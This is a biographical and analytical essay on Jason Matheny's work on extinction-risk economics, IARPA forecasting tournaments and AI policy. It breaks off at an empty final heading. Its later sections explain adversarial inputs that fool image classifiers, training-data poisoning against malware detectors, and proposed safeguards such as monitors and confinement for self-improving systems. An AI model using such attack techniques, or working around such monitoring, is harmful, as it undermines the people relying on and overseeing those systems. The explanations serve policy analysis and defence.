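# Jason Matheny on catastrophic risk and AI, from the Future of Humanity Institute to RAND

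## The economics of preventing human extinction, to 2009

Jason Matheny is an American economist who became president and chief executive of RAND, a large US policy research organisation, in July 2022. In the 2000s he wrote about the chance that humanity might die out, and about what it would cost to make that less likely. Most of his career since then has been in or close to the US government, where he has worked on forecasting, biological weapons and artificial intelligence. His main posts:

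- Before 2009: the World Bank, Princeton University, the Applied Physics Laboratory and the Center for Biosecurity
- 2009 to 2018: the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds outside research for US intelligence agencies; director from 2015
- 2019 to 2021: founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University
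- 2021 to 2022: the White House, where he led policy on technology and national security
- From July 2022: RAND

His official biography, RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), also lists degrees in art history, business, public health and applied economics. He worked first in public health and came to catastrophic risk through biology. In an interview for RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), Matheny recalled working on HIV prevention in India when news broke that scientists had synthesised the polio virus in a test tube. Some of his colleagues had spent decades eradicating smallpox, and it seemed only a matter of time before someone could rebuild that virus in a basement. He read what he could find on biotechnology and risk, and wrote to Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Marshall invited him to Washington.

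The risk that worried him is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Economists compare such risks with ordinary problems using expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion lives has an expected value of 8,000 lives, so very unlikely disasters can still matter a great deal in this accounting.

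The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the effective altruism movement did much to spread this reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford University in 2005, and it ran until 2024. Effective altruism, which uses evidence and argument to try to find where money and effort do the most good, took its name only around 2011, after Matheny's early papers. Matheny later spoke at the movement's San Francisco conference as director of IARPA (Matheny, *Government driven science and technology*, 2016). By then Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism, was investigating global catastrophic risks and had interviewed Bostrom (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015*, 2015). It later funded work at CSET and RAND, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

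Published accounts of Matheny's role at FHI differ. Wikipedia calls him director of research. RAND's biography says only "Oxford University", in a list of his jobs before IARPA. The Future of Humanity Institute, in a news item about his visit as IARPA's director, described him as a research associate from 2009 to 2010. FHI's description is the best evidence, and it suggests a modest role. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counted only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years, and gave the title of research associate to Robin Hanson, who held a professorship in the United States. Matheny's dates at FHI also overlap with his start at IARPA. This evidence fits an outside affiliation better than a management job. The affiliation began after he had published both of the pieces on extinction discussed here.

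### The asteroid calculation

Matheny was at Johns Hopkins when the first of these papers appeared. Lifeboat Foundation's *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*, an undated biography from a group concerned with existential risks, describes him as a doctoral student in health economics who worked on biological weapons and pandemics at the Center for Biosecurity. Health economists routinely ask what a treatment costs per year of life it saves. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Matheny (2007) asked the same question about preventing extinction. He first considered why analysts had neglected the subject, suggesting that they might have thought extinction impossible, inevitable, or beyond anyone's control, or found the philosophical problems insuperable. The field was small, and Baum (2009), reviewing a book on global catastrophes, named the paper as one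 of five recent contributions.

His worked example was a programme to find and, if necessary, deflect dangerous asteroids. The sum has four steps.

1. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion. Extinction now would cost 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life.
2. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact this century is about one in a million.
3. A $20 billion defence would halve that chance, a reduction of one in two million. Multiplied by the life-years at stake, this saves 8 billion life-years in expectation.
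4. Dividing $20 billion by 8 billion gives $2.50 per life-year.

Almost everything depends on the first step. Matheny varied it, and the price rose by a factor of up to 80,000.

| Assumption about the future | Expected life-years saved | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million years, no discounting | 8 billion | $2.50 |
| 1.6 million years, discount rate that declines over time | about 142 million | $140.65 |
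| 1,000 years, no discounting | 5 million | $4,000 |
| Constant discount rate of 1% a year | 500,000 | $40,000 |
| Constant discount rate of 5% a year | 100,000 | $200,000 |

Discounting means counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. The last two rows are easy to reconstruct. At a constant 1% a year, an endless run of years is worth only as much as 100 years today, and at 5% only 20. Whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a million then makes almost no difference, because discounting removes nearly all the value of the years after the first few centuries. A declining rate leaves some weight on the distant future, so the price under that rate stays much lower.

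Even the costs in the bottom rows are not absurd. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) write in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that rich countries usually consider medical spending reasonable below $100,000 per healthy life-year. At 1%, asteroid defence costs less than that, and at 5% it costs twice as much. A government that cares mostly about its living citizens could therefore debate asteroid defence like any other public safety programme. To call it one of the best purchases available, the government would have to count the distant future at nearly full value.

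Matheny was still talking in these terms in 2022, when he told RAND's interviewer that he hoped to be remembered for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". That percentage is one part in ten billion, which would be worth 1.6 million years of life on the 2007 assumptions.

### Whether future lives should count in full

Matheny considered four of the reasons economists have offered for discounting and argued that none applies to the benefits of delaying extinction.

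The simplest reason for discounting future lives is impatience, since people generally prefer to have good things sooner. That may describe how someone handles their own money, but it is a poor reason for ranking one person's life below another's. The consequences are also hard to accept, because at a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today outweighs a billion lives about 425 years from now. Another reason is economic growth, since an extra dollar will do less for our descendants if they are richer than we are. This is a good reason to discount dollars, but it has no bearing on whether a descendant's life is worth less. A third reason is opportunity cost, since money invested now could buy more safety later. This fails for extinction because the money would be useless if humanity died out first.

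The fourth reason is that future people may never exist, so perhaps we should give them less weight. Matheny agreed that this uncertainty matters but thought a discount rate was the wrong way to account for it. The expected value of humanity's future should already include the chance of extinction in every later period, so discounting the total as well would count the same risk twice.

This reply commits him to getting the expected length of the future right, and here the philosopher David Thorstad has pressed hard on estimates of this type. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, raises no objection to counting future lives in full. He accepts that for the sake of argument and disputes how many such lives we can expect. His worked example is the biosecurity estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, but they took their figure of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years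 from Matheny, so the criticism bears on his paper too. (They also misreport his $20 billion defence as costing $1 billion.)

One of Thorstad's three complaints does not apply to Matheny. Thorstad objects to authors who speak of a tiny cut in the total risk over all future time, because such a cut would require extraordinary safety in every century to come. Matheny's defence lowers the risk in a single century.

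The complaint about background risk is justified. Stopping an asteroid secures the long future only if nothing else ends it first. Thorstad shows that if humanity faces the same extinction risk, *r*, in every century, cutting this century's risk by an amount *f* adds *f*/*r* centuries of human life in expectation. For a population of 10 billion, that is 10¹² × *f*/*r* life-years. With Matheny's *f* of one in two million, the cost is $2.50 per life-year only if the total extinction risk is about 1 in 16,000 per century. The cost rises to $400 if the risk is 1% per century, and to $8,000 if it is 20%, which is close to what several prominent writers on existential risk believe about the present century.

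Matheny could answer that 1.6 million years is an average lifespan and so already accounts for later dangers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie defend the number by pointing to *Homo erectus*, which survived for over 1.6 million years, and to mammal species, which typically last 1 to 2 million. But none of those species had nuclear weapons or could engineer a virus. Someone who thinks that these technologies make the present unusually dangerous, and who also expects humanity to last as long as a typical mammal species, must believe that the danger will pass. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis. The hypothesis is contestable, but it could matter even if it is unlikely, because a 10% chance of a future as long as the one Matheny assumes would keep the price at about $25.

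The other weak point is Matheny's assumption that the population stays at 10 billion. Thorstad reports projections by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles below replacement and at most about 30 billion more people are ever born. If each of them lived 80 years, the asteroid defence would save 1.2 million life-years in expectation, at roughly $17,000 each. That is still good value by the standards of rich-country medicine, but far worse than the $100 or so per life-year that Thorstad uses as his benchmark for the best global health charities. His objection does not undermine Matheny's argument against discounting, but it removes much of the enormous advantage that the argument seemed to show.

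Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, updated Matheny's asteroid estimate using the detection programmes that astronomers had actually run. He put the chance of an impact by an object 10 kilometres or more across at 1 in 1.5 million per century, close to Matheny's figure. But he assumed only a 1% chance that such an impact would kill everyone, since scientists do not agree that it would, and only a 1-in-20 chance that early detection would avert the damage. He arrived at about $18,000 per life saved, compared with around $200 if Matheny's $2.50 per life-year is applied to a life of 80 years. By the time Newberry wrote, astronomers had very probably tracked every near-Earth asteroid of that size, for about $600 million, and the best estimate of the remaining extinction risk from asteroids had fallen to 1 in 150 million per century.

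### Which dangers came first

Asteroids suited the method because astronomers can quantify the risk, but Matheny worried more about bioterrorism. He wrote in the 2007 paper that it may be the most severe current extinction risk. This is unsurprising, since he had come to the subject through the synthesis of polio and worked on biological weapons.

Artificial intelligence had a much smaller part. Matheny mentioned recursively self-improving computers only in a passage on technologies that remained theoretical, alongside self-replicating nanotechnology. These computers would repeatedly redesign themselves to become more capable. He worried that they might outdo human ingenuity and create uniquely powerful weapons. He gave no probability, proposed no remedy, and did not discuss whether people could keep control of the machines.

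His second piece on extinction, *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction* (Sandberg, Matheny and Ćirković, 2008), was for a general audience. It appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that keeps the Doomsday Clock, on 9 September 2008, the day before physicists first tested the Large Hadron Collider. It opens with the public fear that the collider might create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

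Their central claim was that a disaster that kills everyone differs in kind from one that kills 99% of humanity, because the survivors of the second could rebuild. Matheny's calculation depends on something like this claim, because it counts the entire future as a benefit of preventing extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit had made the same case decades earlier. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, have since questioned it on demographic grounds. If the population is going to decline anyway, a war or famine that kills a large share of humanity could also prevent a large share of all future people from existing. By Thorstad's account of their analysis, that loss could be within one or two orders of magnitude of the loss from extinction.

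Most of the measures in the *Bulletin* article would have been worth taking even apart from the risk of extinction. The three authors wanted nuclear weapons off hair-trigger alert, safeguards on gene-synthesis equipment, faster detection of new diseases, and research on asteroids and other natural hazards. They also asked governments to monitor emerging technologies, such as nanotechnology and computational neuroscience. Finally, they proposed colonising space "sooner, rather than later", because a species that is spread more widely is harder to wipe out. This proposal had less to offer ordinary security policy, and The Dish highlighted it in *Delaying The Inevitable* (2008).

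Some of the people around them already ranked the dangers differently. At FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks that summer, an informal survey asked participants how likely various disasters were to cause human extinction before 2100. The median answer was 2% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for superintelligent AI. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who used the pandemic figure in their own estimate, warn that such answers are subjective and probably unreliable. Sandberg recalls that FHI's members had discussed the risk from AI for years and considered it one of their main concerns, but that AI safety became a major focus of their research only after Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009 and found that the chapter on AI kept growing.

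## Forecasting tournaments at IARPA, 2009 to 2018

Governments rely on analysts' judgment to assess the risk of a coup or a border war, because nobody can supply odds comparable to those Matheny could take from astronomers for an asteroid strike. At IARPA, he championed research on how good that judgment is and how to improve it. He was programme manager for the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) contest, and he was IARPA's director when a successor, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, began in 2016.

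### How the agency works

IARPA copies the model of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Matheny described the model in an interview for Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023). A would-be programme manager pitches a line of research to senior staff, who ask a standard set of questions: what are you trying to do, how do people do it today, what will it cost, and which tests will show whether it worked? As director, Matheny added questions about theft and misuse. A manager who wins approval gets a budget and little supervision, then picks several outside teams and gives them the same problem. Independent testers score the teams on the same metrics, and those that fall behind usually lose their funding at the end of the year.

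Matheny told Corrin, a journalist at *Federal Times*, in 2015 that the testing took about a quarter of the budget in every programme. The agency also favours risky research, and he put the acceptable chance of success at roughly 5% to 50%. He saw the upper limit as a drawback because the agency tends to pass over valuable problems that are easy but that nobody else is working on.

### Why human judgment looked neglected

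Matheny traced his interest to *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had asked experts for probabilities of political and economic events and then checked them against what happened. In Matheny's summary, the experts in many cases did not do much better than chance. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the study collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. They caution that the experts had little reason to do their best, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and held no formal contest. The book documented how experts forecast under ordinary conditions, but left open how well anyone could do with training and an incentive.

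Matheny justified funding the research with a rough cost-benefit estimate, much like the one in his asteroid paper. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars. He reckoned that making forecasts about such wars one percentage point more accurate would be worth tens of billions, and nobody was spending close to that on better judgment. The estimate depends on more accurate forecasts leading to better decisions. That is a large assumption, because a president who has already decided on a war gains nothing from learning that its chance of success is 40% rather than 50%.

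Matheny's superiors doubted that the forecasting methods would work but protected the research anyway. It helped that he proposed an ongoing test of human judgment, machine learning and combinations of the two on the same questions, rather than asking them to back a particular method.

### The design of ACE

IARPA published its call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program*, on 30 June 2010, with Matheny as the contact. The name refers to combining many people's estimates, including estimates of what would happen if another event occurred first. Each team had to recruit its own volunteers. IARPA gave every team the same questions, about 100 a year, and barred prizes of any monetary value for accuracy.

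The government's testers would recruit a separate pool of forecasters and use the plain average of their answers as the control. To succeed, a team had to beat that average by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second, 50% in the third and more than 50% in the fourth. These targets were demanding, since earlier research had found the plain average hard to beat in many fields.

Most questions would resolve within one to twelve months. That made scoring practical, but it also meant that ACE could not test judgments like those FHI had collected at its 2008 conference about the chance of human extinction before 2100.

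Five university-based teams started forecasting in September 2011. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project began its first year with 2,246 forecasters and its second, which ended in April 2013, with 1,648. The paper counts 85 questions in the first year and 114 in the second. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA then stopped funding the other four teams and funded the Good Judgment Project for two more years. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project's volunteers had made over a million forecasts on more than 500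 questions by the time the tournament ended in 2015.

### Scoring a forecast

IARPA judged the teams by their Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. The tournament's version adds the squared errors for both possible answers to a yes-or-no question. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, which leaves 20% for its not happening, and the event happens. The score is

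(1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

If the event does not happen, the score is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and wrong one scores 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. (Some authors count only one of the two answers, which halves all these numbers.)

Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who believes 80% and says 80% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. Claiming certainty would give that forecaster an 80% chance of scoring 0 and a 20% chance of scoring 2, for a worse expected score of 0.40. The testers also averaged each team's score over all the days a question was open, so teams scored better if they were right early.

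### How far ahead the winners were

Tetlock and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project's best method was 60% ahead of the simple average of forecasts from its own untrained forecasters working alone, and 40% ahead of the other teams. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, quotes the project's figures by year in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*: 60% better than the official control group in the first year and 78% in the second, with margins of 30% to 70% over university rivals. Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the project won all four years, but they gave its lead over a control group as "as much as 60%", which is hard to reconcile with 78%. The accounts may refer to different control groups. If the 60% is right, the project passed IARPA's fourth-year target in its first year.

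Tetlock and colleagues attribute roughly 10% of the improvement in accuracy to recruiting better forecasters, 10% to training, 10% to teams or markets, and 35% to the statistical methods that combined their forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that a training course of less than an hour improved accuracy by 6% to 11% across all four years.

After the first year the project also put its 60 best performers, the top 2%, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. Many psychologists would have expected them to fall back towards the average, since some of their success must have been luck. They did not. These are the average individual Brier scores that Mellers and colleagues report for the second year, by how long a question had been open:

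| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained people working alone were in the last week. Talent was probably only part of the reason, since they also made 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and had able colleagues and a flattering title. The project had not separated these influences when it published its results.

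### What averaging removes

Matheny explained to Statecraft why crowds are valuable, using a simple model in which a person's judgment is the truth plus random error plus systematic bias. Averaging many judgments reduces the random error but not the bias. Suppose the right answer is 60%, and each of 100 people misses it by about 20 points in a random direction. If their errors are independent, the error of the average is about 20 divided by the square root of 100, or 2 points. But if all 100 also tend to guess 10 points too high, the average will be near 70%, even if another 10,000 people with the same bias are added.

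Matheny argued that a diverse crowd also tends to cancel bias, because people with different sources and mental models err in different directions. This is true only to the extent that their biases differ, and people who read the same news may well share them. In the Good Judgment Project, teams beat people who worked alone in every year of the contest, even though the model seems to imply that forecasters should be kept apart so that their errors stay independent. The benefit of sharing information evidently outweighed the loss of independence.

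An average can also be too timid. If ten people each say 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence may justify a higher figure than any of them gave. The project therefore combined its forecasts on the scale of odds, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then pushed the result away from 50%. For an average *p*, the formula is

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ),

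where the exponent *a* sets the strength of the push. With *p* = 0.7 and *a* = 2, it gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.18 to about 0.05. If it does not, the score worsens from 0.98 to about 1.43. The adjustment therefore pays only if events with an average forecast of 70% really happen more than about 77% of the time. The project estimated the exponent from past results, which is a good reason to trust it on similar questions and a weaker one on unfamiliar ones.

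None of this prevents a crowd from scoring badly when an event that nearly everyone thought unlikely happens. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20% and gradually lowered their estimates. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The project's trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, slightly worse than untrained individuals.

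### Did amateurs beat analysts with secrets?

The best-known claim about ACE is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who had classified information. It comes from a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who cited a participant in the project.

The main evidence is a comparison of the project's best methods with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, made by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA. IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened the market on a classified network in 2010. Users traded contracts that earned points if an event happened, so the price served as a probability. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, report that these methods were 34.7% more accurate than the market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014.

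They also concede that this was not a test of superforecasters against analysts, which carries some weight because it goes against their company's commercial interest. Goldstein used a statistical combination of forecasts from all the project's survey forecasters, most of them ordinary volunteers. Oliver pointed out in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the newspaper had printed the claim before most of the data existed. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed by then. The closest thing to a direct test came a year later, when superforecasters trading in their own market did about as well as the project's combined forecasts. This makes it plausible that they would also have beaten the classified market, but nobody ran that comparison.

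The two sides also used different methods. The volunteers stated probabilities, while the analysts traded in a market that may have had too few active traders to work well, and they may often have traded on countries outside their specialities. AI Impacts quotes a remark from the project that the margin over the classified market was about the same as the superforecasters' margin over the project's own public market. If so, traders with classified information did about as well as traders without it. This may not show much about the value of classified information in general, because IARPA had chosen questions it could ask in public.

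Evidence about analysts' ordinary work is mixed. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and found them less accurate than the classified market. But the reports used words such as "likely", so other analysts had to turn them into numbers. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed the conclusion, noting that those analysts had first made their own forecasts on the same questions, which could have influenced how they read the reports. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined some 2,000 forecasts from intelligence reports and found them accurate but too cautious. The project's formula might have corrected much of that error.

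The famous claim is therefore broader than the evidence supports. Volunteers' forecasts, when combined well, beat a prediction market of intelligence staff on the same public questions. That was still a remarkable result for Matheny's programme, and its main lesson was about how to combine judgments.

### Adding machines

Matheny had less to do with the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The agenda for the launch day in February 2016, in Goldstein (2016), *HFC Proposers' Day*, lists Goldstein as the programme manager presenting the competition and Matheny as the director introducing the agency. IARPA explains in *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* that machines can process far more data than an analyst can but lack an analyst's feel for context, so a good system should use both. IARPA had already worked with crowds in ACE, and another of its programmes had generated forecasts automatically from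 public data. Matheny told Corrin that cancelled restaurant bookings and searches for symptoms could give early signs of a flu outbreak.

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin et al., 2024) describes SAGE, a system one team built to combine human and machine forecasts. Forecasters could use a statistical model's prediction as a starting point for their own. The system then merged the human and machine forecasts, weighting them by recency and past skill and correcting for overconfidence. In a competition with 1,085 users and 398 questions, the hybrid system was more accurate than a comparison group of people without machine forecasts. The gain came from assisting people, so it did not show that the models could forecast well without them.

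Language models have since narrowed the gap. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, July 2025) found that the best models appeared to beat the human crowd on 464 questions but were still well behind a group of top forecasters. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than the ones Lu tested.

### Why the intelligence agencies did not keep the tools

Matheny told Statecraft in 2023 that thousands of intelligence analysts had used crowd forecasting tools between about 2009 and 2019, but that he knew of no such effort still running in the United States. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) gives figures that support his account. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the classified market before its funding ran out in 2020, but one official estimated that only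 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. The methods from ACE had even less effect. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material, but none of the officials interviewed knew of any attempt to use the project's kind of forecast in a finished report.

Matheny's explanation was mostly about managers. He said working analysts loved the tools, but managers had little reason to keep them going, so the tools would fall out of use without a senior protector and their own budget. He also mentioned Robin Hanson's theory, which he called "pretty cynical", that leaders care more about protecting their status than about accuracy. He did not claim to know the answer, though he agreed that institutions dislike having their work graded.

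Samotin and colleagues asked the same question of 25 national security professionals, who all knew the tools and may not be typical. Of these, 60% cited bureaucratic politics. Some said that analysts feared a permanent record of their mistakes, or that a market that ignores rank threatens senior people. These answers fit Matheny's account. But 56% cited a lack of interest among decision-makers, and some of their reasons had nothing to do with status. One argued that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. If that is right, Matheny's estimate of tens of billions of dollars was too high, because much of the extra accuracy would never change a decision.

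After working in the White House, Matheny wanted the National Security Council to have quick crowd forecasts of what would happen if it took a particular action. Such conditional forecasts bear directly on a decision. IARPA had asked for them in 2010, when it noted that hardly anyone had studied how to produce them.

The market also had no permanent operator. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the government's most authoritative estimates, took it over and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside a research agency's mission. The tournament model made it easy to start a competition and cut weak teams, but under it nobody was responsible for maintaining the systems that succeeded.

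According to Matheny, IARPA's work prompted a similar British intelligence platform called Cosmic Bazaar, which was still active in 2023. It is unclear whether any American agency has started a replacement since then. The old American market ran on a classified network, and a new one could do the same without any public announcement.

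## AI as fragile technology and national competition, 2015 to 2022

Matheny became IARPA's director in 2015, when machine learning was improving quickly and the agency was investing heavily in it. IARPA's programmes used it to work out where a photograph was taken, transcribe speech in languages that few companies cared about, and search intercepted communications for signs of military mobilisation.

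Matheny took AI more seriously as a danger than he had in 2007, when he mentioned it briefly among technologies that were still theoretical. Eaves (2017), who interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, listed AI, biotechnology and cybertechnology as the three defence technologies that concerned him most. But in public he talked about how easily AI software breaks, and seldom about machines that redesign themselves.

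### Skynet and Flubber

On 7 March 2018 Matheny told a conference that he was "much less worried" about Skynet than about "digital 'Flubber' scenarios". Skynet is the computer network that becomes self-aware and turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and Flubber is a bouncing green goo that causes chaos in a 1997 comedy. Nextgov's *This is Why the IARPA Director Doesn’t Worry About Self-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports that he meant badly engineered systems open to error or outside attack. He was worried about brittleness, a machine-learning system's tendency to fail on unusual, faulty or deliberately altered inputs.

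He had made the same comparison at greater length at Harvard, in the Belfer Center forum *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. The forum took place in February 2018, according to the centre's newsletter (Dugas (2018), in *Cyber Security Project Launches Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*).

One of his examples at Harvard was the adversarial input. He said computer science undergraduates had made a parlour trick of getting a state-of-the-art image classifier to mistake a tank for a school bus. This works because a classifier adds up evidence from many pixel values. Suppose, to simplify, that its score for "school bus" is a weighted sum of those values. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every value by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the weights'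 absolute values. A small colour image has about 150,000 pixel values, so changes too small for a person to notice can together change the answer. Real classifiers are more complicated, but attackers can use the same idea against them.

Attackers can also poison the data from which a system learns. Matheny described hackers who send out a lot of malware that shares a conspicuous feature. Once the defenders' classifier learns to look for that feature, the hackers send the malware they care about without it. He hoped that training classifiers on encrypted data would help. Encryption would keep the data private, but it seems a weaker defense against poisoning, because an attacker's bad examples can be encrypted along with the rest.

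How much this fragility matters depends on where people use the software. Matheny mentioned trading algorithms and power grids that had already gone out of control, and said he was far from comfortable with much automation in targeting decisions. He acknowledged the counterargument that soldiers under stress also make bad decisions about lethal force.

Matheny thought nuclear command was the worst place for automation. His example was Perimeter, which Russia inherited from the Soviet Union. As he described it, the system would retaliate automatically if ground sensors detected a nuclear attack, even if the Kremlin had been destroyed. Its designers wanted to spare leaders from having to decide within minutes on an uncertain warning. Matheny feared that a sensor fault, a computer error or a terrorist's bomb could set it off. David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* he mentioned, describes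 a less automatic system that leaves the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. Perimeter is also decades older than the image classifiers Matheny was discussing, so it is better evidence about the danger of delegating decisions than about any flaw in machine learning.

An investment manager in the audience pressed him on the opposite problem, a machine too clever for people to check. He was asked to consider a system that had run 100 trillion simulations, put the chance of a Chinese attack within a week at 73%, and recommended striking first. Matheny replied that governments had used statistical models of military tension for decades without handing decisions over to them, and that he could hardly imagine American commanders doing so. When the questioner asked about the Chinese, the moderator, Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon chief of staff, said that they too would probably think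 twice. Earlier in the evening, however, Matheny had said that other countries seemed less cautious than the United States about automating high-stakes military decisions.

The Skynet comparison makes the long-term worry about AI sound sillier than it is. Writers on existential risk such as Bostrom worry about a very capable system pursuing a goal that its designers specified badly, and the system need not be conscious or vengeful. When Matheny defined Flubber at Harvard, he included machines that programmers had "poorly specified", which is the same mistake in a weaker machine. So he had not ruled out the larger danger, but an official who heard only the joke could easily have thought he had.

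### The 2016 research plan

The White House had already addressed the larger danger in a document that Matheny helped produce. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) lists him as co-chair of the task force behind it, with Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation. The task force began work after a request in June 2016 and published the plan in October. Its job was to set priorities for federal spending on AI research, especially in areas that industry was likely to neglect. Federal agencies had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015.

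The task force chose seven areas: long-term research, collaboration between people and AI, ethical and legal questions, safety and security, shared data, standards, and the workforce. On safety, it warned that designers cannot test every situation, that systems that keep learning after release may become unpredictable, that people's responses to a system can affect its safety, and that programmed goals may differ from what the programmers intended. It also asked for research on adversarial inputs and contaminated training data.

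The safety chapter ends with a paragraph on "recursive self-improvement", the possibility that Matheny had raised in 2007. The task force wanted research on four safeguards:

- monitors that check whether a system still behaves as its designers intended
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods by which a system could infer what its users value
- values that a system provably cannot alter when it modifies itself

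The paragraph can't be treated as Matheny's personal view, because the task force had eleven other members and thanked seventeen more contributors, and the plan does not identify who wrote what. At Harvard he called himself one of the plan's co-authors. In June 2017 he had said that "we", meaning IARPA, co-led the strategy.

The plan stayed in use after the administration that commissioned it left office. Matheny told the Harvard audience that agencies were still using it to guide their investments, and Parker said at an event covered by Federal News Network that the Trump White House was "very pleased with the gist". The government's 2019 update kept the seven priorities and added an eighth, on partnerships with industry. By then, according to CSET's biography of him, Matheny had also served on the White House Select Committee on AI, which was created in 2018.

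### What he told effective altruists

Matheny (2017) was more open about his motives in a talk to effective altruists on 3 June 2017. He said he had thought about researching emerging risks himself, but that others, such as Bostrom, were smarter. He joined the government to get more money to people like them.

He used an expected-value argument to recommend government jobs to his listeners. An official with a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision influences $1 billion in expectation, and he said that even fairly junior staff could have that much influence. The calculation measures how much money an official might influence, but not whether the official would direct it better. With sums that large, a confident mistake would also be expensive.

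He said surprisingly little about AI itself. He listed "AI accidents" and autonomous weapons among the future risks IARPA was assessing, and mentioned White House groups on the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. He did not bring up superintelligence. The talk may not show everything he thought, because he was speaking as a serving official and joked that he had no slides because they were harder to get through government review.

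He made similar points to other audiences. He told the students at Harvard that public service gave them a chance to improve humanity's long-term welfare. In an interview with The Cipher Brief at a security conference in about 2017, he said he had a finite "anxiety budget" and worried most about the few events that could derail human progress, naming nuclear war, biotechnology, autonomous systems and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In July 2017 the staff of the Computer History Museum in California asked for his favourite piece of advice. *How IARPA’s Technologies Are Protecting the National Security of the United States* (Lloren, 2017) records that he gave them Bostrom's "MaxiPOK" rule, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He said his favourite book was Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* and that biological risks kept him up at night.

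These remarks make it hard to argue that he kept one set of beliefs for effective altruists and another for the public, though he did change the justification. He talked to effective altruists about cost-effectiveness and how much good a career could do, and to security audiences about threats to the United States. He could also bring national security to people interested in doing good. In October 2019 he gave a public lecture for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the topic announced by CSER (2019) was his new think tank's approach to AI and American national security.

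### Would we regret building it?

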